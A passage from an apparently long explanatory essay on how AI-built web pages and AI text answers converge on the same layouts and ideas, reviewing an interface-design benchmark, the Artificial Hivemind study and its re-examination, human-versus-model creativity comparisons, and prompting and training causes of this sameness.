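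The evidence so far suggests that AI-built pages can share a look without the benefits of familiarity. On the café's site, CodePen's writer found that the menu links stopped working once a visitor opened the gallery page. The other restaurant's site had grey text too pale to read and a form without a properly attached label, which screen readers need. Imteyaz and colleagues found the same gap between appearance and function in a larger test. They built two design principles into each brief. On tasks that tested interaction, such as letting people undo a mistake, four of the five tools met 6% of the principles or fewer. On layout and styling tasks, most tools met more than three-quarters. The tests forbade outside libraries, which may have kept the tools from using some ready-made interaction code, and newer models should do better.

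A layout that is familiar to some users may be strange to others. A Japanese shopper who is used to dense pages, for example, may find the sparse international style unusual. Goree and colleagues had data only on American and English-language sites, so their study can't show whether layouts have converged in Japan or whether Japanese users would welcome that.

The reply is strongest for the restaurants. Their customers want the opening hours and the menu, and are unlikely to care that a restaurant across town has the same italics. CodePen's writer thought the café's page looked quite decent and liked the prospect of AI raising the standard of cheap websites. Without AI, the café might have been able to afford only an old template, which would also have looked like other cafés' sites, or no site at all. Companies that sell themselves on being different, such as the clients of Ottignon's agency,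 lose more by looking like everyone else, but they can more easily pay a designer to replace the default.

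## A test of 15 models on 160 interface briefs

Imteyaz and colleagues compared five AI tools with one another but had no human designs for comparison. For *Design Creativity Bench* (2026), Rusia, Bhole and colleagues gave 160 interface briefs to 15 AI models and to human designers, then scored how much the designs resembled one another and how fully each met its brief. Rusia, Bhole and their colleagues all work for Kombai, which sells AI software for designing interfaces.

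### One goal, two products

The benchmark has 80 tasks, each an ordinary screen from a working application: 18 dashboards, 18 listings, 16 tables, 11 multi-step forms, 10 detail pages and 7 settings pages. Rusia and colleagues wrote each task as two briefs with the same goal but different products, brands and content.

One brief asks for a mortgage preapproval form for a brand called Hearthline. The borrower is Maya Patel, who earns $128,000 a year and wants to buy 18 Alder Street for $420,000 with $84,000 down. The form should let her enter her details, review her eligibility and move to the next step. The brief doesn't mention colours, typefaces or layout, so whoever designs the form chooses them.

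Each model produced one web page per brief for a desktop screen, normally without outside images or code libraries. It started each brief with no memory of its earlier pages. This produced 2,400 model designs. The human designers made one design per brief.

### From two web pages to one number

Ordinary image embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for pictures, barely distinguish a page with new wording from a page with a new layout. Rusia and colleagues therefore compared pages part by part:

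1. **Cut.** Software finds every container on the page that holds at least two elements and covers at least 6,000 pixels, such as a menu, a table or a form panel. These segments can sit inside one another.
2. **Embed.** Two existing image models turn a picture of each segment into embeddings. The researchers trained an extra layer for each on tens of thousands of before-and-after pictures of edited segments. The layer learned to ignore new text, colours, icons and spacing, and to react when an edit deletes, reorders or rearranges the contents.
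3. **Match.** An algorithm pairs the segments of one page with those of the other. It leaves two segments unmatched if their similarity is below 0.45.
4. **Weigh.** Large segments count for more. Those below the first screenful count for less, and pop-ups for very little.
5. **Add colour.** A language model reads each page's palette from its code, and a formula compares the two palettes.

If *s* is the similarity of two matched segments, *w* the weight of each segment, and *W* the total weight of a page, the score for pages A and B is

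$$S=0.9\,\frac{\sum \min(w^A,w^B)\,s}{\max(W_A,W_B)}+0.1\,S_{\text{colour}}$$

where the sum runs over the matched segments. The distinctiveness of the pair is 1 − *S*.

Suppose one mortgage form has a form panel (weight 0.6), a side menu (0.3) and a header (0.1), and another has a form panel (0.5), an eligibility summary (0.3) and a header (0.2). The panels have a similarity of 0.7 and the headers 0.9. The menu and the summary have a similarity of only 0.2, so they are not matched and add nothing. The layout part is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.44. If the palettes have a similarity of 0.8, *S* is 0.9 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.48, and the distinctiveness is about 0.52.

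The formula mostly measures composition. Two pages with the same layout and opposite palettes can differ by only 0.1, and at least one of the two embeddings was trained to ignore changes in lettering as well. Two sites that share a cream background and serif headings but arrange their content differently would therefore count as distinct. As a result, the benchmark provides little evidence about the look that critics of AI-built websites complain about most.

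The formula also counts a difference in fullness as a difference in design. If one page has twice the weight of the other, the layout part can't exceed 0.5, even when every segment on the emptier page has an exact match on the fuller one. The researchers reduce this effect by capping each page's weight and dropping repeated copies of an element, but they don't eliminate it.

### How well the score agrees with people

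In one check, three reviewers looked at 100 cases, each showing two pairs of designs, and picked the pair whose designs were more alike. They reached a usable verdict in 80 cases, and the score matched it in 82.5% of those. The reviewers agreed with one another 85% of the time, so the score did nearly as well as another person would.

However, Rusia and colleagues had used those cases to choose among scoring methods, so the result somewhat overstates how well the score works. For an independent check, reviewers judged whether the two designs in each of another 100 pairs would pass as distinct or whether one was a rehash of the other. When one pair of each kind is picked at random, the distinct pair gets the higher distinctiveness score 85% of the time.

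Language models asked to make the first comparison did slightly better than the embedding score. The best, Grok 4.6, agreed with the reviewers in 88.5% of the cases it decided. But the researchers also edited designs in three steps, each meant to raise or lower the design's similarity to a reference. The embedding score moved in the right direction in all 18 sequences and Grok's scores in 15, so the researchers chose the embedding score.

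These checks did not test the score on human work. The independent check used only pairs of generated designs, and the extra layers were trained on pages written by four AI models. Human designers may build a page in ways that the software measures as unusual but a viewer would never notice, such as nesting its panels differently. If so, the score would exaggerate how distinct the human pages are. A check on pairs that include human work would show whether it does.

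### What the three results mean for one brief

| Measure | What it compares | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | Two designs for the same brief | 0.592 (two models from different companies) | 0.764 (a human and a model) |
| Creative range | Two designs for the two briefs of one task | 0.581 (one model's pair) | 0.902 (the human pair) |
| Appropriateness | One design and its brief's criteria | 93.4% to 99.2% met | 98.0% met |

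Originality is the reverse of between-model sameness, so a higher score means less sameness. The 15 mortgage forms for the Hearthline brief make 99 pairs in which the two models come from different companies, and originality is the average distinctiveness of those pairs. Over all 160 briefs the average is 0.592, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.582 to 0.602. The human designer's form and a model's form differ by 0.764 on average. The most original model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 0.646, and the least original, Kimi K3, scores 0.547.

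Paying more didn't guarantee originality. A page by Claude Fable 5.1 typically cost $5.33 and took 14 minutes, and the model scored 0.558. A page by Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 12 cents and took less than a minute, and the model scored 0.637.

Creative range measures how much a model's design changes when the product changes. Suppose the brief paired with Hearthline's asks for the same kind of application form, but for pet insurance, with another brand, a dog and a monthly premium. The distinctiveness of a model's two forms is its score for that task, and its creative range is the average over all 80 tasks. The 15 models average 0.581, from 0.634 for GLM-5.3 down to 0.472 for GPT-6 Astra.

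When the same model designs for two unrelated tasks, such as a mortgage form and a patient dashboard, the average distinctiveness is 0.811. A new product therefore changes a model's page much less than a new task does. Some of that similarity is appropriate, since two application forms need many of the same fields. But the two human designs for a pair, such as a mortgage form and an insurance form, have a distinctiveness of 0.902, which is higher than the average for a model's designs for unrelated tasks.

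To measure appropriateness, the researchers wrote true-or-false criteria for every brief. The Hearthline brief has 18, 12 of them critical. The address must appear, the page must be an application, not an advertisement, and any loan amount must equal $336,000, the price minus the down payment. Claude Opus 5.5 met 99.2% of criteria across all briefs, and five of the 15 models beat the human designers' 98.0%. The most common failures were a missing control for something the brief asked for (33%) and sample figures that didn't add up (26%).

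In the benchmark, "appropriate" means that the right things are on the page, which is a modest standard. The Hearthline list, for example, requires a button for the next step but doesn't require the button to work. The older tools that Imteyaz and colleagues tested did far worse on interaction than on layout.

### How the most original model can be the least varied

GPT-6 Astra comes first for originality and last for creative range. An invented example with three models and two briefs shows how that can happen:

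| | Mortgage form | Insurance form |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Split screen | Split screen |
| Model B | Stacked cards | Numbered steps |
| Model C | Stacked cards | Numbered steps |

In this example, two designs are 0 apart if they share a layout and 1 apart if they don't. Model A differs from both other models on both briefs, so its originality is 1, but it uses the same layout for both, so its creative range is 0. Models B and C each use a different layout for each brief, so their creative range is 1. They match each other on both briefs but differ from Model A, so their originality is 0.5.

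Astra is a mild version of model A. It composes pages in a way that other companies' models don't, and it uses much the same composition for most products. GPT-6.1 Sol, also from OpenAI, follows the same pattern, with 0.642 for originality and 0.487 for range. Across the 15 models, the rankings for originality and range are almost unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.13), although 15 models are too few to rule out a moderate link in either direction.

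Which measure matters more to a client depends on which model its competitors use. Astra's originality protects Hearthline if its rival uses a different model, but if the rival also uses Astra, their forms may be much the same.

Rusia and colleagues used this reasoning to build an overall score, which estimates how far a new design will be from a typical AI design already in use. Creative range measures that distance if the same model made both designs, and originality measures it if different models did. The chance that one model made both is the sum of the squares of the models' market shares. Based on usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, that chance is about 0.10, so originality gets a weight of 0.9 and creative range 0.1.

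That is an average over all users. For someone who uses the most popular model on OpenRouter, the chance is 0.19, which is that model's share of the traffic. OpenRouter's data also leaves out people who use coding tools such as Claude Code directly, so nobody knows the real shares for interface design. Astra still leads the overall ranking because it meets more criteria, but Grok 4.7 scores higher on the weighted mix of originality and range alone, at 0.639 to 0.629.

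### What the human designs can stand for

The human figure for originality, 0.764, is the distance between a person's page and a model's page. The researchers had only one human design per brief, so they couldn't measure the distance between two people's pages, which is the baseline for judging how alike different models' pages are. The distance between two groups doesn't show how spread out either group is. If three model pages stood at 1, 2 and 3 on a line and three human pages all stood at 8, the average distance would be 6 between a human page and a model page, 1.3 between model pages, and 0 between human pages.

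That extreme is unlikely, because the human pages vary a great deal from brief to brief. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* summarises an experiment in which commercial language models' answers to three standard creativity tasks were more alike than people's answers. Those tasks did not involve interfaces, though, and designers trained on the same conventions could agree more than the public does.

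Rusia and colleagues used a thought experiment instead of a measurement. They took one brief, a screen for managing staff permissions at a clinic, and worked out 51 different structures that a competent designer could defend. They weighted each by how conventional a language model judged it, and the most likely structure got 8.3%. By the measure introduced at the start, these weights give an effective number of about 41 structures, and two designers choosing independently would pick the same one 3% of the time. Both figures depend on the weights, which nobody checked against real designers. If half of all designers chose the most familiar structure, two designers would pick the same one at least a quarter of the time.

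The 0.902 for creative range has a different problem. For the models, the same model always answers both briefs. For the humans, Rusia and colleagues mention several designers but do not say who made the two designs in a pair, and they acknowledge that their data can't show how much one designer repeats herself. If two people made them, some of the difference between humans and models comes from comparing two authors with one. It would be fairer to pair one model's mortgage form with another model's insurance form, which the 2,400 designs already allow.

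The human designers also adapted published designs from galleries such as Behance and Kombai's own, partly to save time. Kombai describes its gallery as more than 20,000 "standout" designs, so its curators have already filtered out the ordinary ones. If a designer adapts one gallery page for the mortgage form and another for the insurance form, the score between the two forms mostly reflects how varied the gallery is. That would help explain why the human pairs differ even more than a model's designs for unrelated tasks.

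Rusia and colleagues defend letting the designers use a gallery of unusual references by saying that designers often work this way, and the interviews with designers support this. But the models had no gallery, so some of the gap between the designers and the models comes from access to those references. Giving the gallery to both groups, or to neither, would show how much.

Even the most original model scores 0.12 below the human figure, which is outside every model's margin of error. By this score, a model's page is clearly closer to another model's page on the same brief than to a human's. The direction of the second result is probably right too, since the gap of 0.32 is very large. Its size is much less certain, because the choice of references and the unknown number of designers per pair both push it upwards.

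### Models without art direction

Rusia and colleagues left the models at their default settings and gave no instructions about style or variety. Their test fairly represents someone who types in a request and takes the first result, but skilled designers don't use models this way, and model makers don't expect them to. OpenAI's *Frontend prompt instructions* are text for developers to paste in so that a model avoids the usual look of generated interfaces, much like Anthropic's design skill.

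Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, measured how much direction can change a model's designs. They had GPT-5.5 make ten web pages for each of 100 briefs that supplied the content. They scored each set of ten with the Vendi score, a version of the effective number calculated directly from similarities. Ten identical pages score 1, and ten completely different ones score 10. The average was about 2.4.

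They then had a language model compare thousands of existing web pages and list 485 attributes on which their designs varied. For each new page, a program drew a random combination of attributes, in roughly the proportions found among the existing pages, and GPT-5.5 built a page to match. GPT-5.5's score rose to 4.1, and Kimi K2.6's rose from 3.2 to 4.1.

GPT-5.5 could therefore already make more varied pages than it did by default, when something outside the model settled choices that the brief left open. A designer can do the same by specifying a layout before prompting. Triaridis and colleagues did not score human pages this way, so it is unclear whether 4.1 out of 10 is still low by human standards.

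Kombai says that its own software, which makes design decisions for a task and draws on the company's library, raises a model's originality by up to 13 points and its creative range by up to 23. These are maximums, so most models gain less. Even with the full gains, the average model in the benchmark would score 0.72 for originality and 0.81 for creative range, below the human scores of 0.76 and 0.90.

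Kombai profits if readers conclude that models repeat themselves and that a good library of references is the cure. Its staff chose the briefs, the score and the material the human designers could consult, and its product works from the same kind of material. The researchers declare this interest and publish the formulas and the weaknesses of the human comparison. Outside Kombai, Imteyaz's team and *Mine, Sample, Render*, a paper from Microsoft and Stony Brook University, also describe repetitive pages. The findings still need an independent test with other designers and a different score.

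### Why a check against the brief misses sameness

If all 15 models had returned the same Hearthline form, with Maya Patel's details in the right fields and a loan of $336,000, each would have met all 18 criteria, but originality would have been zero. A reviewer using the list looks at one page at a time, so can't see whether it resembles the others. The models' near-perfect marks for appropriateness therefore don't rule out a high degree of sameness, and neither does a client's approval if the client checks the work only against the request.

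A design can also score high on originality because it is incomplete, since a form with half its fields missing looks different from 15 complete ones. When the researchers later scored 18 more models, many of them small and cheap, Seed 1.6 Flash reached an originality of 0.810, above the human figure, but met only 73.7% of the criteria. Appropriateness and originality have to be read together, and only the human designs scored high on both.

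Asking for originality may not prevent similar designs. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, studied 73 websites that graduate students built with AI for 73 different businesses, from taco trucks to a veterinary clinic. The marking scheme rewarded "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics", but one way of grouping the homepages still put 64 of them into six recurring looks. The most common look, a banner above a grid of identical cards, appeared on sites for IT firms, a barber and an app for credit card rewards. Other reasonable settings for the grouping software gave between three and twelve looks. The study also had no human-made sites for comparison, so some of the similarity may be typical of small businesses' websites in general.

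Nine students recorded themselves at work. In a preliminary, partly unchecked analysis of the recordings, only 3.4% of their 440 spoken judgments of the tool's output mentioned originality. Most were words like "good" or "cute". In a survey of 58 students, those who were more satisfied with their sites, or rated them higher, had not made more distinctive ones. Boussioux and colleagues point out that each student sees only her own site, while the company that runs the tool can see everyone's.

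A reviewer needs other pages for comparison, and briefs rarely include them. Hearthline could name five competitors whose forms its own must not resemble. Before starting, its designer could also give the same brief to three or four models and treat whatever their layouts have in common as what a rival is likely to get.

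## The Artificial Hivemind study and its re-examination

Giving the same brief to several models widens a designer's choice of ideas only if their outputs differ. Researchers have tested this mainly with text. In the best-known test, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported that language models from different companies give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

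According to KQED, the study began after a lecturer at Northeastern University noticed in 2024 that his students' essays all sounded like old textbooks, although the students lived in different parts of the country and had probably not worked together. He mentioned the similarity to a former student, Liwei Jiang (not the Harry Jiang who surveyed artists), who decided to investigate it.

### How the study measured sameness

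Jiang's team took 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used a language model to pick out the 26,070 that have no single right answer. About 15% of these ask for brainstorming or ideas. The team chose 100 requests, checked by hand that each was open-ended, gave them to more than 70 models, and reported detailed results for 25 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow considerable randomness.

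They then turned every answer into an embedding and compared the answers in pairs. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to different requests, the study's only baseline, had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers. Average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, though the same company makes both.

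The study's most famous example was a request for a metaphor about time. The 25 models gave 1,250 answers in total. The researchers reduced each answer's embedding to two numbers so they could plot it, and saw just two clusters. The larger cluster compared time to a river and the smaller one to a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human ratings of the models' answers. But they didn't ask people to answer the 100 requests themselves, so the study can't show whether human answers would have been more varied.

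### The time metaphors

Almost a year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the study in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about 12 topics, including time, love, silence and the internet, and collected 50 answers per model for each topic. They also re-analysed 2,150 of the original time metaphors, which Jiang and colleagues had shared privately. These came from 43 other models in the study, not the 25 on the famous chart.

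The first problem was the chart, which reduced each answer to two numbers. In the new data, two numbers preserved only 25% to 41% of the variation among the answers, and preserving 90% took between 60 and 110. Clusters that were far apart in the full embeddings could therefore look like one on the chart. Software that searches the full embeddings for groups found 4, 5 or more than 40 in the original data, depending on the method. The exact count means little when methods disagree that much, but only deliberately coarse settings gave as few as two.

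A more direct check used no embeddings. A language model, Claude Fable 5, read each metaphor and noted what it compared time to:

| Time compared to | 15 newer models (750 answers) | 43 original models (2,150 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The percentages for the newer models add up to more than 100 because some answers contained several metaphors. The answers also included many rarer comparisons, such as a glacier, a calligrapher and a candle.

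The claim of two clusters is therefore wrong. Weaving was a small minority in both sets, and in the original data it was not the second most common idea. But the correction makes the models look more uniform, because one idea dominates instead of two. Among the 617 newer answers that used a single metaphor, 85% used the river. The effective number of ideas was 1.86, below the 2 that two equally common clusters would give. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that the answers are diverse.

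The famous chart of answers about time also gives an exaggerated impression of how much the models repeat themselves on other subjects. Schaeffer and colleagues fixed their 12 topics before collecting any answers, and each model repeated itself more on time than on any other topic. When they pooled the answers of all the models, time was the third least varied topic.

### What a similarity of 0.8 can show

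The choice of baseline is a bigger problem than the chart. Jiang and colleagues measured the similarity of answers to one request against that of answers to different requests, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Such pairs share no topic or vocabulary, so their median similarity is about 0.11. If any two people answered the same request and stayed on topic, their answers would be more similar than that.

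Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a stricter baseline, using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They found such pairs in two ways, by grouping embeddings and by having a language model label the idea in each answer. The median similarity was 0.72 for pairs found by the first method and 0.70 for pairs found by the second. Similarity was above 0.8 for 32% of the pairs from the first method and 20% from the second, so a score above 0.8 does not show that two answers share an idea.

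The original answers still pass the threshold more often than that. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs were above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to add variety, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. A little algebra shows what this implies. Let *f* be the share of pairs that express the same idea and *d* the share of different-idea pairs that pass the threshold. If every same-idea pair passes, then

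$$0.612=f+(1-f)\,d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{0.612-d}{1-d}$$

*f* is 0.43 when *d* is 0.32 and about 0.52 when *d* is 0.20. If some same-idea pairs fall below the threshold, *f* must be larger. On these figures, at least two pairs in five repeat an idea.

The comparison is rough, however, because the 61.2% describes answers from one model at a time, while Schaeffer and colleagues pooled the answers of 43 models. The figure may also count requests rather than pairs of answers. For ordinary sampling, Jiang and colleagues counted the requests whose *average* similarity fell in each range, and they seem to have done the same here. Counting every pair in the 43-model data would give a cleaner ratio.

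A third measure in the original study has a similar weakness. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if each model's answers resembled only one another, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable, because that is how many would be represented in a random 50 answers. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so by this measure the models are partly distinct. The weakness is that nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each answered 50 times.

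The re-examination still supports the finding that models repeat ideas, both within one model and across companies. The effect is much smaller than the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 suggests, and both studies leave open how it compares with people's answers.

### Comparing models with people

The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back at least to Heraclitus. If most people would also say "river", the models may be reflecting them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online volunteers but suspected most of the submissions came from AI and did not use them. Other researchers have found ways around this problem.

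Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models in *We're Different, We're the Same*, the study that Duke University summarized. For the main comparison, they kept one model from each of seven companies so that related models wouldn't inflate the similarity. In the first test, people and models listed unusual uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. In the second, they wrote a chain of words, each suggested by the one before. In the third, they listed ten words as unrelated as possible. Because the participants might have used AI, the researchers also compared their answers with ones that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots spread, and found broadly similar variety.

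On the first and third tests, the average model scored slightly higher than the average person for originality, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses for the objects, the gap between people and models in mean distinctiveness fell from 0.28 to 0.14, so perhaps half of it comes from how models phrase their answers. Five versions of Meta's Llama differed from one another about as much (0.441) as the models from separate companies did (0.445).

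Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, asked how much of the range of human answers a model can reach. Their method works in four steps:

1. Draw two separate, equally large samples of human answers.
2. Embed the first sample and measure how far each answer is from its 15th nearest neighbour. The median of these distances becomes the radius.
3. Generate as many model answers as there are human answers in a sample.
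4. Count a human answer in the first sample as reached if at least one model answer lies within the radius. Repeat the count with the second human sample in place of the model's answers.

As a baseline, a second group of people covered about 89% of the first group's uses for a rope, while the average model covered 35%. The models did best near the middle of the human range and fell furthest behind at its edges. On Harry Potter fan fiction, they covered 47% of the human passages. The passages they missed were more likely to bring in characters from outside the books or use fragmentary prose.

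The fan fiction comparison is the weaker one. The models answered a one-line request for a story of 200 to 250 words, while the human passages came from stories fans wrote for one another. That must explain some of the difference. The five models were also small, open models, well behind today's best. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, increased their reach on the rope task from 21% to 50%, but more of their answers fell outside the human range.

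Both of these studies use embeddings, and Wenger worked on both. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech instead counted exact matches. Parikh asked 105 models 96 questions of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each. *Oak* made up 95% of the answers to the tree question. When asked to pick a word, the models chose *serendipity* 46% of the time. *Oak* still came first in 95% of the answers when Parikh dropped the one-word limit, so the limit wasn't the cause.

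For 20 of the categories, psychologists had recorded what people say first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. When asked for a fruit, 14% of people said *orange* first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were *orange*. One of the two exceptions was countries, because the people were American and two-thirds of them named the United States.

| Study | Task | Measure | Models | People |
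|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and Kenett | Uses for objects | Mean distinctiveness | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Wenger and Kenett | Chain of words | Mean distinctiveness | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Wenger and Kenett | Ten unrelated words | Mean distinctiveness | 0.665 | 0.819 |
| Yang and colleagues | Uses for a rope | Share of human answers reached | 35% | 89% |
| Yang and colleagues | Ten unrelated words | Share of human answers reached | 39% | 89% |
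| Yang and colleagues | Harry Potter stories | Share of human answers reached | 47% | 89% |
| Parikh | One-word answers, 20 categories | Share taken by the top answer | 69% | 36% |

Parikh's human figures come from American students who, in about 2004, listed as many examples as they could. He used only their first answers, so the procedure does not exactly match the one used for the models. A fairer count gives each model one vote, as each person had. With that count, the effective number of answers on the 14 categories with full human data was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people.

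Still, a question like "Name a tree" invites a typical example, and *oak* is a good answer to it. The census shows that models agree on what is typical far more than people do. It provides less evidence about tasks that ask for something new, but the other two studies help there. The three studies used different methods and their results agree, so the evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's is now much stronger than it was with the Hivemind study alone.

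### Whether prompting is enough

Jiang and colleagues also tested min-p sampling as a remedy. Its inventors claimed that this rule for choosing each next word adds variety without producing nonsense. It made near-identical answers rarer, but most answers were still very similar. The researchers concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", so that users would not have to do anything themselves.

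Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the failure of one sampling rule, min-p, is not evidence about other remedies, and that the study presented no evidence that a change in training would work. Schaeffer had also re-analysed the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected, and found no sign that min-p increases variety. If it doesn't, its failure in the study was to be expected.

They then tried rewording the request for a metaphor in five ways, for example by asking for one without clichés or by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Across all topics and measures, each rewording beat the plain request in about 80% to 92% of comparisons. With the strongest rewordings, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers the labelling model could not classify.

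These gains are partly superficial. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The answers may have used fresher words for many of the same ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not check whether the metaphors were good.

Wenger and Kenett found the same limit when they compared models with people. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible, and promising them $200 for the top score, raised the distinctiveness of the uses they suggested for objects from 0.459 to 0.576, which closed about two-fifths of the gap with people. Telling them to be bland and soulless also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from changing the usual instructions at all.

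Parikh's census shows why a request for originality can disappoint. When he asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, they gave 12 different fruits, up from 4 when he asked for any fruit. But 44% of the answers were *durian* and another 34% were *rambutan*. A person who asked three chatbots for an unusual fruit would probably get the same one at least twice. Claude's move from Inter to Space Grotesk was similar.

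So the Hivemind study doesn't show that only training can help. But the evidence doesn't show that prompting alone is enough either, because asking every model to be original tends to produce a new common answer. Prompts that include a choice made outside the model, such as the random page attributes that Triaridis and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, seem to help more.

### Three years of models

The problem persists in newer models. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, which includes models from 2026, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805, about the same as Jiang and colleagues found with older models.

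In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), Patel, Crossman and colleagues, including Wenger, examined whether answers from different companies' models were becoming more alike over time. They asked 68 models, released by 12 companies between March 2023 and July 2026, for unusual uses for ten objects, and also gave them the Hivemind study's 100 requests. They sorted the models by release date into nine groups and, within each group, measured the distance between answers from different companies.

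On uses for objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the oldest group of models to below 0.40 in the newest. On the 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. The direction was the same in all 1,000 re-runs with different selections of models, so no single model accounts for the decline.

The second decline is tiny, though, and the first depends a good deal on the oldest groups, which contain few models. Some of the lost variety may have been error, since an early model that misunderstood the task would have looked distinctive. Each model answered each prompt only once, and there were no human answers for comparison.

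In Parikh's census, successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen moved closer to the common answers, while some of the latest Claude models moved away from them. When he compared only models of similar size, he found no trend across the whole field.

Parikh's data also suggests that one cause is the lengthy reasoning many recent models do before answering, an effect Patel and colleagues did not separate out. When Parikh switched reasoning off in 25 models that allow it, 22 gave less conventional answers. If that holds for creative tasks, some of the apparent convergence comes from a setting that users can sometimes change.

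### From words to designs

None of these experiments involved images or page designs, and a model's defaults in text do not predict its defaults in visual design. Parikh's models gave the answer *blue* about 80% of the time when asked to name a colour, yet AI-built websites became known for purple and then cream.

Similarity between texts could overstate or understate similarity between designs. Two models might propose the same idea for a phone app, and two designers could still draw it so differently that no customer would connect the two versions. Or the models might propose different ideas and then build both with the same serif headings and rounded boxes. A text embedding would miss the difference in the first case and the resemblance in the second. Tests on the pages themselves, such as the benchmark of interface designs, are better evidence about layout.

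The results apply more directly to the parts of design done in words, such as early research, where designers already rely on chatbots. Several of the Hivemind requests were small branding jobs, including the phone-case description and the motto.

Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) came closest to this kind of work in *IDEAFix*. They wrote 81 short briefs with the help of experts, for products such as an irrigation system, services such as buying a train ticket online, and strategies and procedures. Five models answered each brief with a list of ideas of at most two sentences each. The researchers also tried 25 prompts, many modelled on methods that designers and engineers use to avoid obvious solutions.

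Every method-based prompt produced more novel ideas than a plain request. Simple instructions to be wild or go beyond the obvious did better than most elaborate methods. Adding a surprising adjective to the brief also helped. Product briefs produced the most novel ideas, and service briefs the most conventional.

Across all the prompts, however, the five models' ideas were similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. Carichon and colleagues took this as support for the Hivemind study, but their evidence has the same gap, because they had no human answers to the 81 briefs. A team of people working on an irrigation system today might also propose sensors and an app. Knowing about the tilt towards technology can still help a designer predict which ideas her competitors are likely to get from a chatbot.

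Asking more chatbots is only a partial remedy. When Yang and colleagues pooled the answers of their five models, each added model covered fewer new human answers than the one before. The pool still covered less than a single human sample did, even though it contained more answers. For a naming session or a first round of concepts, a few more people are likely to add more variety than a few more models.

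## Why models fall back on common forms

Most of the models in these tests compared time to a river, even though they came from rival companies. Companies train their models in similar stages, and common answers could become more likely at any stage. A model first learns to continue vast amounts of text, which makes it a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example requests and answers. Tuning on people's preferences follows, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards results that a program can check, such as a correct sum. When the model is in use, settings such as temperature affect how a program draws each answer from it.

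Suppose a base model, asked for a café's homepage, would produce a centred headline over a photograph with probability 0.5, a split screen with probability 0.3 and a page set like a printed menu with probability 0.2. These numbers and the results that follow from them are illustrative. A real model writes a page's code one word fragment at a time and has no list of layouts.

### Frequency and the likelihood objective

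Models may repeat what they have seen most often, as probably happened with Tailwind's indigo buttons. But frequency alone doesn't explain why one answer dominates. Parikh compared models' one-word answers with how often each word occurs in large text collections. Of the words the models gave in each category, their top answer was the most common in those collections only 14 times out of 96. *Potato* is a more common word than *carrot*, yet only 4 of 828 answers for a vegetable were *potato*. If the models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency, the top answer would have made up 12% of answers on average, but it made up 63%.

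That test counts a word wherever it occurs. People may write "potato" more often in recipes and still write "carrot" when they want a typical vegetable, so a word's frequency as a typical example could explain more than Parikh's figures suggest.

The base model learns by adjusting its probabilities to make the training text as likely as possible, which is the likelihood objective. If *p* is each layout's share of the data and *q* the model's probability for it, the average penalty is

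$$L=-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i$$

and it is lowest when *q* equals *p*. For the café layouts, a model that matches the data has a penalty of 1.03. A model with probabilities of 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05 would have a penalty of 1.46, so training would push it back towards the data. In principle, then, the objective copies the variety in the data and doesn't reduce it. The copy can still disappoint, because half of all café owners would get the centred headline.

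*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this reading. It found that output could be less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning on examples could correct both errors.

### How preference tuning narrows the choice

Preference tuning raises the probability of answers that score well, while a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution to this problem. The best possible tuned model gives an answer *y* the probability

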